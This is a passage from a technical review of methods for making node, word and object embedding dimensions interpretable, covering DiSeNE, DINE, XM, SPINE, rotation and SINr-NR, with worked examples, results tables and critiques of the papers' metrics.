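A positive pair with a dot product of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, while a negative pair with the same dot product adds 2.13. The version published in 2025 renames this requirement "connectivity preservation". The new name is more accurate, because the loss measures fit to the graph, not whether an explanation is true of a model.

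DiSeNE's values are non-negative, so its dot products cannot be negative. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the "edge likelihood" it computes is at least one half, even for nodes at opposite ends of the graph. The likelihoods can be used to rank pairs of nodes, but they are not realistic probabilities.

Dimensional interpretability means that each dimension corresponds to a part of the graph. A formula assigns edges to dimensions, and the disentanglement loss encourages different dimensions to have different edges. There is no separate loss term for dimensional interpretability.

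### Comparing edges instead of dimensions

DiSeNE scores a dimension's importance for an edge by comparing its product on that edge with its average product $\bar{p}_d$ over all edges of the graph:

$$\phi_d(u,v) = p_d(u,v) - \bar{p}_d, \qquad p_d(u,v) = h_d(u)\,h_d(v)$$

The explanation subgraph of $d$ contains the edges with a positive score. DINE's utility compares the dimension with the other dimensions on the same edge, which can lead to a different answer. Take a graph with four edges and a two-dimensional embedding, in which the average product is 0.5 in dimension 1 and 0.4 in dimension 2:

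| Edge | Product in dimension 1 | Product in dimension 2 | Explained dimension, DINE | Explained dimension, DiSeNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | none |

Edge C has a large product in both dimensions, so DiSeNE puts it in both explanations. This suits social networks, where two friends may share more than one group. Edge D has a small product in both dimensions, so it belongs to neither explanation. Leaving out such edges keeps the explanations clean, but together they may cover only part of the graph, and none of DiSeNE's metrics counts the missing edges.

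With DiSeNE, nearly every dimension is certain to have an explanation, whereas with DINE nearly every edge is certain to appear in one. A DiSeNE dimension's scores add up to zero over all edges, so if its products vary, some edge must have a positive score. This holds even for a dimension whose values are so small that it hardly affects any prediction. Doubling all its values would quadruple its scores but leave its subgraph unchanged, so the subgraph doesn't show how much the dimension matters to the embedding.

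The score is also a Shapley value. Piaggesi and colleagues point out that it matches LinearSHAP, a method for linear models, with the graph's edges as background data. LinearSHAP gives an absent dimension its average value, and for a sum of products the Shapley value then reduces exactly to the formula above. A positive score therefore means that the dimension adds more to the edge's dot product than it does on average. Piaggesi and colleagues write that it means the dimension makes the edge more likely, which holds only relative to that average. In the table, dimension 1 adds 0.1 to the dot product of edge B but scores −0.4, because it adds 0.5 on average.

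### Keeping dimensions apart and preventing empty ones

Structural disentanglement means that each dimension captures an independent structure. Piaggesi and colleagues add up the scores for each node to get its affiliation with each dimension, $F_{ud} = \sum_v \phi_d(u,v)$, and penalise similarity between the columns of this table:

$$\mathcal{L}_{dis} = \sum_{d}\sum_{l}\big[\cos(F_{:,d}, F_{:,l}) - \delta_{dl}\big]$$

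The symbol $\delta_{dl}$ is 1 if $d = l$ and 0 otherwise, which cancels each column's similarity with itself.

To save computation, they drop the average from the scores, which leaves $F_{ud} \approx h_d(u)\sum_v h_d(v)$. The sum is the same for every node $u$, so each column of $F$ is a column of the embedding multiplied by a constant, which does not affect cosine similarity. The loss therefore simplifies to the sum of the cosines between the embedding's columns. Because all values are non-negative, the loss is zero only if no node is active in two dimensions.

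They justify dropping the term by saying it becomes negligible when a graph has many more edges than nodes. This is doubtful, because the term is the number of nodes times the average product over edges, and an average doesn't necessarily shrink as the number of edges grows. In the four-node example, with a and b at (1, 0) and c and d at (0, 1), the remaining term and the dropped term both equal 2 for node a in dimension 1. The simplified loss is still sensible, but it rewards orthogonal columns, not separate attribution scores.

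A column of almost nothing but zeros can be orthogonal to all the others, so training could satisfy this loss with empty dimensions. An entropy term prevents that. If $\pi_d$ is dimension $d$'s share of the sum of all embedding values, the term is

$$\lambda_{ent}\left(1 - \frac{\mathcal{H}}{\log K}\right), \qquad \mathcal{H} = -\sum_d \pi_d \log \pi_d.$$

DiSeNE's size penalty has the same form as DINE's size loss but is smaller for dimensions of unequal size, because DINE computes its shares from products of values, which exaggerate differences in size. If the values in one of two dimensions add up to 3 and those in the other add up to 1, DiSeNE's shares are 75 and 25 per cent, and its penalty is 19 per cent of the maximum. DINE's shares are 90 and 10 per cent, and its penalty is 53 per cent of the maximum. DiSeNE's disentanglement loss also ignores the size of a dimension, so DiSeNE penalises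 communities of different sizes less.

### Results on four graphs

DiSeNE's versions of comprehensibility and sparsity weight each edge by its score, which can change the results considerably. Suppose a subgraph contains all 50 edges of a community, each with a score of 0.9, and 50 other edges, each with a score of 0.1. Weighting the edges raises its precision from 0.5 to 0.9 and its F1 from 0.67 to 0.95. The results are therefore not comparable with those in the DINE paper. The DiSeNE averages include all 128 dimensions, and sparsity is now one minus the normalised entropy, so higher is better for both measures.

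The table gives the preprint's results for Cora, Wiki, a Facebook network and PPI, a network of protein interactions. InfWalk is an embedding method related to DeepWalk. DiSeNE has two versions, one with a fully connected encoder and one with a convolutional encoder, which also mixes in information from a node's neighbours.

| | Cora | Wiki | Facebook | PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility, DeepWalk | 0.363 | 0.356 | 0.602 | 0.281 |
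| Comprehensibility, InfWalk | 0.281 | 0.288 | 0.658 | 0.312 |
| Comprehensibility, DeepWalk with DINE | 0.511 | 0.496 | 0.813 | 0.569 |
| Comprehensibility, GAE with DINE | 0.569 | 0.591 | 0.843 | 0.484 |
| Comprehensibility, DiSeNE (fully connected) | 0.822 | 0.755 | 0.971 | 0.484 |
| Comprehensibility, DiSeNE (convolutional) | 0.834 | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.515 |
| Sparsity, DeepWalk | 0.183 | 0.165 | 0.130 | 0.136 |
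| Sparsity, InfWalk | 0.211 | 0.185 | 0.318 | 0.177 |
| Sparsity, DeepWalk with DINE | 0.317 | 0.266 | 0.226 | 0.188 |
| Sparsity, GAE with DINE | 0.290 | 0.252 | 0.195 | 0.198 |
| Sparsity, DiSeNE (fully connected) | 0.504 | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.282 |
| Sparsity, DiSeNE (convolutional) | 0.496 | 0.418 | 0.304 | 0.254 |

On Cora and Wiki, DiSeNE leads clearly on both measures. If Wiki has 11,592 edges, as in the DINE paper, a typical DiSeNE explanation is as concentrated as a subgraph of about 230 equally weighted edges, compared with about 960 for DeepWalk with DINE and about 2,500 for plain DeepWalk.

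InfWalk is the sparsest method on Facebook, although Piaggesi and colleagues say in their discussion that DiSeNE has the highest value. InfWalk's explanations are compact but do not match communities well, with a comprehensibility of only 0.658, compared with 0.971 for DiSeNE.

On PPI, DiSeNE is sparser than DeepWalk with DINE but less comprehensible, with a best comprehensibility score of 0.515 against 0.569. Its subgraphs may be too small to cover whole communities, or they may match something other than communities. In the published version, Piaggesi and colleagues rename comprehensibility "topological alignment" and acknowledge that it measures only one aspect of what people can understand. They suggest that in biological networks, protein complexes or regulatory circuits may be easier to interpret than communities. A dimension that captured a protein complex inside a larger community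 would get a low score, though a biologist might find it useful.

### Do the subgraphs fit the dimensions?

A subgraph can agree with a community without correctly describing its dimension, so two of DiSeNE's new metrics compare the subgraphs with the values in the embedding.

Overlap consistency tests whether correlated dimensions have overlapping explanations. For every pair of dimensions, Piaggesi and colleagues divide the number of edges that the two subgraphs share by the number that appear in either. They also calculate the squared correlation between the two columns of the embedding. The metric is the correlation between these two quantities over all pairs. An embedding can have many overlapping dimensions and still score well, as long as the pairs that overlap more are also more strongly correlated.

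On PPI, the convolutional DiSeNE scores 0.887 and DeepWalk with DINE scores 0.855, while plain DeepWalk scores 0.015. The fully connected DiSeNE scores 0.548, below both versions of DINE. When dimensions are well separated, most pairs have almost no overlap or correlation, so the few remaining pairs may largely determine the score.

Positional coherence measures whether a node's value in a dimension reflects its distance from that dimension's subgraph. A node's closeness is the sum of $1/(1 + \text{distance})$ over the subgraph's nodes, so a subgraph node one step away adds 0.5 and one three steps away adds 0.25. Piaggesi and colleagues correlate closeness with the embedding values, then divide the total correlation by the average total they get after shuffling the subgraphs among the dimensions. A result of 1 means a dimension's own subgraph predicts its values no better than another dimension's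 subgraph does.

On Cora, DeepWalk scores 1.08, the two DINE embeddings 1.79 and 2.32, and the two versions of DiSeNE 5.21 and 5.30. This is good evidence that DiSeNE's subgraphs belong to their particular dimensions. However, the ratio does not show how strong the relationship is, since correlations of 0.5 against 0.1 and of 0.05 against 0.01 both give 5.

The third new metric, plausibility, concerns individual predictions. Computing it requires graphs in which the correct explanation is known, so Piaggesi and colleagues generate graphs with 32 cliques of ten nodes each. They train a simple classifier on the embedding, for example to predict whether an edge exists, and use SHAP to estimate each dimension's contribution to a prediction. Plausibility is the average F1 between the dimensions' subgraphs and the correct clique, weighted by these contributions, with negative contributions counted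 as zero. If three dimensions contribute 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2 and have F1 scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, the plausibility is (0.54 + 0.06)/0.9, or 0.67.

DiSeNE's advantage over DINE depends on the structure of the graph. In a ring of cliques, DeepWalk with DINE scores 0.943 for link prediction and DiSeNE 0.973. When the cliques are attached to a Barabási–Albert random graph, DINE falls to 0.744 and DiSeNE only to 0.943. The gap is wider when a classifier has to identify which nodes of this second graph belong to a clique, where DiSeNE scores 0.820 and the better of the two DINE embeddings 0.351. Because the researchers planted the cliques and so know where they are, this is a stronger test than agreement with detected communities, but the graphs are much simpler than real networks.

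### Explaining dimensions by properties of nodes

In *Generating Human Understandable Explanations for Node Embeddings*, Shafi, Chatterjee and Eliassi-Rad (2024) describe nodes by properties they call "sense features" rather than by communities. They consider fifteen and keep seven, because many are highly correlated. The seven include a node's degree (its number of edges) and its clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of its neighbours that are connected to each other). They also include eccentricity, the distance to the farthest node, and a measure derived from PageRank, an algorithm that rates nodes by how often a random walk visits them.

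For each node $k$, XM multiplies every value in the embedding $y_k$ by every value in the list of properties $f_k$:

$$E_k = \frac{y_k f_k^\top}{\lVert y_k\rVert\,\lVert f_k\rVert}$$

The result is the node's Explain matrix, which has a row for each dimension and a column for each property. Shafi and colleagues rescale its entries to between 0 and 1 and take a large entry as a sign that the property defines the dimension.

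A single Explain matrix isn't enough to establish this. Suppose a node has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), a degree of 0.8 and a clustering coefficient of 0.2, with both properties scaled to between 0 and 1. If we leave out the division by the lengths, the rows are (0.72, 0.18) and (0.08, 0.02). The entry for degree is four times the entry for clustering in both rows, and it would be for any embedding of this node, because every row is a multiple of the same property list. A large entry means only that the embedding value and the property are both large at this node.

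Finding out whether dimension 1 represents degree requires checking whether the two vary together across nodes, for example by averaging the matrices. If a hub's embedding and properties are both (1, 0) and a clique member's are both (0, 1), the average matrix links dimension 1 to degree and dimension 2 to clustering. Shafi and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are for individual nodes and that explaining a large network requires further analysis of a set of matrices. The user therefore still has to combine XM's local explanations into a global one.

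XM adds two terms to the loss of an existing method. The sparsity term penalises the sum of absolute values in each column of the Explain matrix, to remove weak links between dimensions and properties. The orthogonality term penalises the dot products between rows, so that different dimensions depend on different properties. Substituting the definition of the matrix, before any rescaling, gives for rows $i$ and $j$

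$$E_k[i,:]\cdot E_k[j,:] = \frac{y_{k,i}\,y_{k,j}}{\lVert y_k\rVert^2}.$$

The properties have cancelled out, and the remaining product is zero only if the node is inactive in at least one of the two dimensions, so this term pushes each node towards a single active dimension. The sparsity term does the same, because for a given set of properties it is smallest when only one value in the embedding is non-zero. As the formulas stand, both terms encourage code sparsity, and neither rewards a dimension for following degree or any other property across nodes.

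The number of properties also limits how many dimensions can be explained separately. Shafi and colleagues use 128 dimensions and seven properties, but at most seven non-zero rows of length seven can be orthogonal to each other. Even a perfectly orthogonal average matrix would therefore leave at least 121 dimensions without an explanation. They observe that many rows are close to zero and suggest using this to choose a smaller number of dimensions.

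### The nuclear norm and link prediction

Shafi and colleagues measure the quality of an Explain matrix by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. They borrow this from image processing, where reducing the norm removes noise. The norm is an easily minimised substitute for a matrix's rank, the number of simple patterns (one column times one row) needed to build it. For an email network embedded with SDNE, a type of autoencoder, the norm is about 8 without XM. It falls to 1.8 with the sparsity term, 2.1 with the orthogonality term and 1.6 with both. They interpret this to mean that two simple patterns can now approximate a matrix that used to need eight.

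But the definition makes every Explain matrix a single column times a single row, so before rescaling its rank is 1 and its nuclear norm is exactly 1. Shifting and scaling the entries can raise the rank to at most 2, so a norm of 8 doesn't mean that the matrix combined eight patterns. The differences in the norm must come from the sizes of the rescaled entries. If the largest entry is set to 1, the norm is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if all other entries are zero. A fall from 8 to 1.6 would then mean that most entries had become much smaller. That makes the matrix easier to read, but it shows greater sparsity rather than lower rank.

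They also offer an argument from entropy. They compare $B = E_kE_k^\top$ with the corresponding matrix $A$ for a hypothetical optimal embedding, and derive a lower bound on an entropy-based measure of the difference between them:

$$D(A\,\|\,B) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert A\rVert_2 - \lVert B\rVert_2\big)^2$$

From this they conclude that reducing the norm of $B$ reduces the bound, which is true only as long as $B$ has the larger norm. If the norm of $A$ is 1, reducing the norm of $B$ from 3 to 1 lowers the bound from 2 to 0, but reducing it further to 0 raises the bound to 0.5. A smaller lower bound also doesn't guarantee a smaller difference, so the argument gives little reason to think that XM's explanations approach the optimal ones.

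To test link prediction, Shafi and colleagues apply XM to four embedding methods on six networks, train a small neural network on 60 per cent of the edges and test it on the rest. XM's score, on the same ranking measure as in the DINE tests, is on average within 2 per cent of the original methods'. They describe the loss as marginal and note that users can reduce it by weakening the constraints. Because the neural network can recombine the dimensions freely, the test shows that the embeddings keep the information needed to predict edges, but not that they preserve the original dot products.

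### Communities and roles

The Karate Club network shows how much the choice of vocabulary matters. The club split after a dispute between its instructor and its president, so a description by communities puts them on opposite sides. In the embedding that Shafi and colleagues study, the two men, both hubs, are close together and have similar Explain matrices, in which degree and PageRank stand out. In an ordinary student's matrix, the main features are instead eccentricity and the average degree of his neighbours.

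A role such as "hub" means the same in any network, and a reader can understand it without knowing any of its members, whereas a community is specific to one graph. But most of the properties in XM's list don't indicate where a node is. Shafi and colleagues show this on a barbell graph, two cliques joined by a bridge. Ordinary members of the two cliques have almost identical matrices and can be told apart only with positional properties, such as the number of steps to a chosen node in one clique.

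Explanation sparsity also means something different here. A dimension explained by degree has a one-word explanation, though it may be active at every node in the graph. The explanation is short because the list of properties was fixed in advance, and a dimension that represents something outside the list will get a poor explanation or none. Shafi and colleagues warn that a bad choice of properties can make the matrices useless. They also don't want the dimensions to match the properties one to one, because the embedding would then lose the more complex information that makes it better than the properties alone at predicting edges. More training cannot remove this limit on comprehensibility, because the properties cannot explain the information that the embedding adds to them.

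Many graphs also include node attributes, such as a user's age. DiSeNE deliberately leaves these out. *Disentangled & Self-Explainable Node Embeddings (DiSeNE)*, a summary on Khosla's website, explains that when a network mixes structure and attributes during training, many combinations of the two can lead to the same prediction, so several explanations may be equally plausible. DiSeNE's users can add the attributes afterwards as separate columns.

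*TACENR* (2026) combines all of these vocabularies, but it explains the positions of nodes rather than the dimensions. It trains an interpretable model to reproduce the similarities between node embeddings, and then identifies which features most influence a node's position. These features can describe the node's proximity to other nodes, its structural role or its attributes. In tests on embeddings from supervised training, it identified important features better than existing methods that explain predictions for a specific task.

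Explaining the whole embedding avoids having to find a meaning for each of 128 columns, but it gives up decomposability. The choice of axes still matters for embeddings learned without labels, because the technique gives more weight to dimensions with higher variance. In the four-node example, both dimensions have a variance of 0.25 before the rotation, but afterwards one has 0.5 and the other zero, so the weights change even though every dot product stays the same.

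## Word and object dimensions judged by people

The comprehensibility scores for graph embeddings measure agreement with communities, not whether people understand a dimension. Human understanding is easier to test with word embeddings, because any speaker of a language can tell whether a few words belong together without knowing how the model works. Most of the word methods below are outdated. They give each word one fixed embedding, whereas language models compute a new one each time the word occurs. But their tests show how people, rather than a formula, judge individual dimensions.

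### The word intrusion test

Chang and colleagues devised this test in 2009 for topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a collection of documents into themes. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell used it for word embeddings in 2012. The usual version has four steps:

1. Choose a dimension and rank all words by their value in it.
2. Take the four words at the top.
3. Choose an intruder from the bottom half of the ranking that is also in the top 10 per cent of some other dimension.
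4. Shuffle the five words and ask a judge which one does not belong.

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, give the example "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", where the intruder is "identity". A judge who guesses finds the intruder 20 per cent of the time, so an embedding with meaningless dimensions should score about the same.

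Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024) explain in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding* that the intruder has to rank high in another dimension because a word that ranks low everywhere may be rare or very specific. Without this rule, judges could pick out the intruder by its rarity, and their success would wrongly count as evidence that the dimension is interpretable.

Judges do not have to say what the other four words have in common. In the example, one judge might think of ships and another of heavy industry, and both would reject "identity". A high score therefore shows that a dimension's top words look coherent, but not that people agree on its meaning.

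### Sparse factorisation and SPINE

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell called their method non-negative sparse embedding, or NNSE. It starts from a table $X$ of corpus statistics, with a row $x_i$ for each word that records which other words it occurs with. NNSE approximates each row as a sum of a few patterns from a learned list $D$. The weights $a_i$ of these patterns are the word's new embedding:

$$\min_{A,D}\ \sum_i \Big(\lVert x_i - a_i D\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a_i\rVert_1\Big) \quad \text{with } a_{ij} \ge 0 \text{ and } \lVert D_j\rVert \le 1$$

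The first term measures how badly the sum of patterns reproduces the row, and the second adds up the weights, so each extra pattern adds to the penalty. The length of the patterns is limited because training could otherwise halve all the weights and double all the patterns, which would halve the penalty without changing the approximation.

A non-negative embedding represents a word only by properties it has, not by those it lacks. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) justifies this constraint with psychological studies in which people described concepts by a few characteristic properties. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but is unlikely to add that it has no Statue of Liberty.

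Faruqui and colleagues apply nearly the same formula to a finished embedding, so users need no corpus. They replace the limit on the patterns with a penalty on their size, and the version they tested on people allows negative weights. That version turns 300-dimensional GloVe embeddings, a standard type at the time, into 3,000-dimensional ones in which 91 per cent of the values are zero.

An average like this can be misleading for common words. One of their embeddings has 500 dimensions and is 98 per cent zeros, so each word has ten active dimensions on average. Yet three animal words they examined share 102 active dimensions, so explaining any one of these words completely would mean describing at least 102 dimensions.

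SPINE also starts from a finished embedding but uses an autoencoder, as DINE later did for graphs. Its 1,000 hidden values lie between 0 and 1, and negative inputs become exactly 0. The loss has three parts:

$$L = \text{reconstruction loss} + \lambda_1 \sum_h \max(0,\ \bar{z}_h - \rho^*)^2 + \lambda_2\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_h z_h(x)\big(1 - z_h(x)\big)$$

Here $z_h(x)$ is the value of dimension $h$ for word $x$, $\bar{z}_h$ is the dimension's average over all $N$ words, and $\rho^*$ is a target of 0.15. The second term penalises dimensions whose average is above the target. This alone does not ensure sparsity, because a dimension with the value 0.15 for every word meets the target. The third term penalises values between 0 and 1. It adds 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13, per word for that dimension, but nothing for a dimension that is 1 for 15 per cent of the words and 0 for the rest. Subramanian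 and colleagues found that adding the third term gave 22 per cent more sparsity on GloVe and 67 per cent more on word2vec, another standard embedding, at a similar reconstruction loss.

Because the second term is calculated for each dimension separately, it also favours dividing words between dimensions over having them all use the same one. Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, and every word has a 1 in one of them and a 0 in the other. The sum of values is the same whether all words use the first dimension or half of them use each, but SPINE's second term is 0.72 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

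### What the judges found

Subramanian and colleagues ran the intrusion test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They tested all 300 dimensions of the original GloVe and word2vec embeddings, 300 random dimensions of the corresponding SPINE embeddings, and 300 dimensions of the 1,000-dimensional embeddings that they made with the sparse coding method of Faruqui and colleagues. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. If all three disagreed, the researchers picked one of the answers at random.

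The table gives the results in per cent, along with scores on three of the seven tasks they used to compare how useful the embeddings were. Question classification means sorting questions by the type of answer they ask for. Noun phrase bracketing means deciding which two words of a three-word phrase belong together. The word similarity score is the rank correlation between cosine similarities and human ratings of word pairs.

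| Embedding | Intruder found | All three judges agree | Question classification | Noun phrase bracketing | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23 | 22 | 82.8 | 73.1 | 66.8 |
| GloVe, sparse coding | 28 | 21 | 89.2 | 70.3 | 66.8 |
| GloVe, SPINE | 68 | 47 | 88.2 | 74.9 | 64.8 |
| word2vec | 26 | 18 | 88.4 | 78.1 | 68.4 |
| word2vec, sparse coding | 42 | 28 | 91.8 | 72.2 | 63.7 |
| word2vec, SPINE | 75 | 48 | 92.4 | 75.4 | 62.8 |

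GloVe's dimensions are barely distinguishable from meaningless ones. On 300 questions, guessing would average 20 per cent with a standard error of 2.3 points, and GloVe scores 23 per cent. SPINE's lead is far too large to be chance, but many of its dimensions are still unclear. If every dimension were either obvious to the judges or a pure guess, SPINE's scores of 68 and 75 per cent would mean that 60 and 69 per cent of its dimensions were obvious.

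Agreement among judges is not a reliable sign that a dimension is meaningful. Three judges guessing at random would all choose the same word 4 per cent of the time. For GloVe, all three agreed on 22 per cent of the questions and at least two agreed on 76 per cent, but the group's answer was right on only 23 per cent. At least two judges therefore chose the same wrong word on more than half of the questions, so something other than the dimension made those words stand out.

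Faruqui and colleagues had reported a much smaller improvement, from 57 per cent for dense embeddings to 71 per cent for sparse ones. Their table shows that these figures are accuracy, although their text describes them as agreement between judges. They also used three judges, with 100 questions for each kind of embedding. But they took only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each of four embeddings, and these may well be clearer than the rest. That would help explain why their dense embeddings scored 57 per cent, while GloVe and word2vec score 23 and 26 per cent across all their dimensions.

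Part of the gap between SPINE and sparse coding may also reflect how each was tuned. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic measure of coherence that correlates with human judgements, while capping the reconstruction loss. For sparse coding, they kept the recommended settings, which Faruqui and colleagues had chosen for performance on a word similarity task.

As for usefulness, Subramanian and colleagues write that SPINE does significantly better on a majority of tasks. Compared with the original embeddings, SPINE scores higher on six of seven tasks with GloVe, but with word2vec it scores higher on only three and lower on four. Sparse coding also beats SPINE on five tasks with word2vec. SPINE scores lower than both original embeddings on word similarity, the most direct test of whether cosine similarities survive the change of dimensions. The other six tasks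 train a classifier, which can recombine the dimensions freely.

The number of dimensions also affects the balance between coherence and task performance. With 2,000 or more, SPINE's dimensions became more coherent but performance on the tasks fell severely, and with 500 they became less coherent. Subramanian and colleagues point out that the extreme case is one dimension per word. Each dimension would be easy to explain, but the dot product of any two different words' vectors would be zero, so the embedding would contain no information about similarity. Such a dimension also could not pass the intrusion test, because only one word would have a value above zero and the other "top" words would be arbitrary.

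### Rotating the axes

Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, keep all 300 dimensions of an embedding and turn the axes. They use a family of criteria from factor analysis. If $\lambda_{ij}$ is the value of word $i$ in dimension $j$ after the rotation, they minimise

$$f = (1-\kappa)\sum_i \sum_{j \ne l} \lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{il}^2 \;+\; \kappa \sum_j \sum_{i \ne l} \lambda_{ij}^2 \lambda_{lj}^2 .$$

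The first sum is large when a word has large values in several dimensions, and the second is large when a dimension has large values for several words. With $\kappa = 0$, the four nodes of the earlier example score 0 when the two communities lie on the axes and 2 after a rotation by 45 degrees, so minimising $f$ recovers the readable axes.

Results were good for small values of the weight $\kappa$ and much worse for $\kappa = 1$, which ignores the first sum. One likely reason is that minimizing the second sum mainly makes all dimensions equally strong, which does little to group words that belong together. For one dimension, the second sum equals the square of the total of all $\lambda_{ij}^2$ minus the total of all $\lambda_{ij}^4$. With 306,491 words, the squared total is by far the larger part. A rotation only moves the total of squares between dimensions, so the sum of these squared totals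 is smallest when all dimensions are equally strong.

Park and colleagues called their test word intrusion but used no human judges because they had too many embeddings to compare. They divided the intruder's average distance from a dimension's top five words by those words' distance from each other. If the intruder's average distance is 0.8 and the top words are 0.5 apart, the ratio is 1.6. A ratio of 1 means the intruder doesn't stand out.

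The best rotation raises the ratio from 1.26 to 1.60 for skip-gram embeddings, the type that word2vec produces, and another rotation raises it from 1.10 to 1.29 for GloVe. Rotation doesn't change the distances between words, so the improvement must come from which words each dimension groups together. Before rotation, the top words of one skip-gram dimension were "householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic". After rotation, one dimension had "twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet" and another had "receptors, receptor, neurons, apoptosis, neuronal".

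Sparse coding scores worse on this ratio than leaving the embeddings unchanged, with 1.09 for skip-gram and 1.05 for GloVe. Human judges found the opposite in the tests by Faruqui and colleagues and by Subramanian and colleagues. The ratio may be biased against sparse embeddings if it uses distances within the sparse embedding itself. Two words that share few active dimensions are far apart there even if their meanings are close, which pushes all distances towards the same value and the ratio towards 1. The ratio is therefore better evidence that rotation improves on the original axes than that rotation beats sparse coding.

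Rotation preserves cosines, so scores on word similarity and analogies stay the same. Sparse coding lowers accuracy on grammatical analogies, such as completing "big, bigger, small", from 0.652 to 0.594, and its non-negative version lowers it to 0.480. Sparse coding does slightly better than rotation on some classification tasks, but it uses ten times as many dimensions.

A rotated dimension has two ends, and an explanation has to cover both. On one dimension, the highest-scoring words are "criticizes, excelled, tended, much, criticized" and the lowest-scoring are "october, july, april, september, june". Park and colleagues found that when one end of a dimension is coherent, the other tends to be less so. The end with the larger absolute values is usually clearer. A non-negative dimension avoids this problem because only its high end needs explaining.

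### Communities as dimensions

Prouteau and colleagues build a network of words instead of using sparse coding or rotation. An edge joins two words that occur together more often than chance would predict. The Louvain method groups the words into communities, and each community becomes a dimension. A word's value on a dimension is the share of its connections that go to that community. If a quarter of the connections of "mint" lead to words in a cooking community, its value on that dimension is 0.25.

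They compared this method, called SINr-NR, with SPINE on French news text with a vocabulary of 323,000 words. Their version of the intrusion test uses only three top words and an intruder, so a random guess is correct 25 per cent of the time. The 19 judges, master's students in language technology, could also say that they hesitated between two words or that all four seemed to fit. Each question went to three or four judges, and the test covered 200 dimensions of each model.

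| Answer, in per cent | SPINE | SINr-NR |
|---|---|---|
| Right intruder | 36 | 35 |
| Hesitated, intruder among the two | 20 | 25 |
| All words fit together | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong intruder | 14 | 12 |
| Hesitated, intruder not among the two | 10 | 11 |
| No coherence | 19 | 15 |

Prouteau and colleagues add up the first three rows to get 62 per cent for SINr-NR, which they compare with word2vec's 26 per cent in the SPINE study. This comparison is unfair because the tests differ in language, vocabulary and number of words. The 62 per cent also includes hesitations, where judges chose two of the four words, and a random pair would include the intruder half the time. Judges who chose a single word were right about three times in four for both models, which is better evidence that the dimensions are meaningful.

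These results are also a rare human check on the idea behind DINE's comprehensibility score, that a dimension is understandable if it matches a Louvain community. Here the dimensions are Louvain communities by construction, yet judges found the intruder outright only 35 per cent of the time. The test was hard, and SPINE did no better on it. The way SINr-NR assigns values may also have contributed to the low rate. A rare word with all its connections in one community gets the highest possible value there, so the top words may be obscure even if the community as a whole is not.

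Understanding a dimension can also require knowledge of the corpus. In an embedding from the British National Corpus, a collection of English texts, the three strongest dimensions for "mint" concern cooking herbs, electric guitars and coinage. The guitar dimension is puzzling unless the reader knows that the corpus contains classified advertisements describing instruments as in mint condition.

SINr-NR has a clearer advantage in stability. When Prouteau and colleagues trained SPINE repeatedly on the same text, in most cases over 80 per cent of a word's nearest neighbours changed from one run to the next, compared with 38 to 50 per cent for word2vec and far fewer for SINr-NR. An explanation of SPINE's dimensions may therefore apply to only one training run.

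### Sparsity or the choice of axes

A rotated embedding generally has no zeros, so dimensions can become more coherent without them. Human judgements support this. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) uses independent component analysis, which recombines an embedding's dimensions to make the new ones as statistically independent as possible. Three annotators found intruders more often for the new dimensions than for word2vec's original ones, though usually only one end of a new dimension was interpretable.

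Having many zeros does not seem to be enough either. Faruqui and colleagues chose settings for sparse coding that make at least 90 per cent of the values zero, while SPINE's target allows up to 15 per cent of a dimension's values to be 1. Sparse coding is therefore designed to be about as sparse as SPINE or sparser, but its dimensions scored 28 and 42 per cent with the same judges who gave SPINE 68 and 75.

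This suggests that the choice of axes produces much of the gain, but sparsity is still relevant. Park's criterion favors axes that give each word a few large values and many small ones, and independent component analysis usually finds similar patterns in word embeddings. Both methods therefore choose axes by a soft version of sparsity, without forcing any values to zero. It is harder to isolate what sets SPINE apart, because compared with a rotation it has more dimensions, no negative values, a non-linear encoder and settings tuned for coherence. None of these studies had the same judges rate both SPINE and a rotated embedding.

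### Object dimensions from odd-one-out choices

People judge the dimensions of word embeddings only after the embedding is finished. Hebart and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, instead learned an embedding of objects from human choices. Participants saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. The researchers derived 49 dimensions from 1.46 million such choices about 1,854 objects, then asked other people to name the dimensions.

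The third picture in each trial provides context, so different trials bring out different properties of the same object. For example, in *Core dimensions of human material perception*, a related study of materials, participants judged chrome to be similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, but not when it was tin. Over many trials, the choices reveal many grounds for similarity without the researchers suggesting any.

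*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* describes how the model learns. Each object starts with 90 random values between 0 and 1. For objects $i$, $j$ and $k$, the predicted probability that people will pair $i$ with $j$, and so reject $k$, is

$$P(i,j) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}.$$

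Suppose dimension 1 stands for food and dimension 2 for metal, with ginger at (2, 0), granola at (1, 0) and an iron at (0, 2). The dot product of ginger and granola is 2 and those of the other two pairs are 0, so the predicted probability that people reject the iron is 7.39/9.39, or 79 per cent. Training raises the probability of the choices people made, while a penalty on the sum of the values pushes unnecessary ones towards zero. After training, the researchers delete every dimension in which no object reaches 0.1.

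The penalty and the ban on negative values have to select the axes, because the probabilities, like other scores based on dot products, do not determine them. In this method sparsity has its effect by determining the axes, so sparsity and the choice of axes are not rival explanations.

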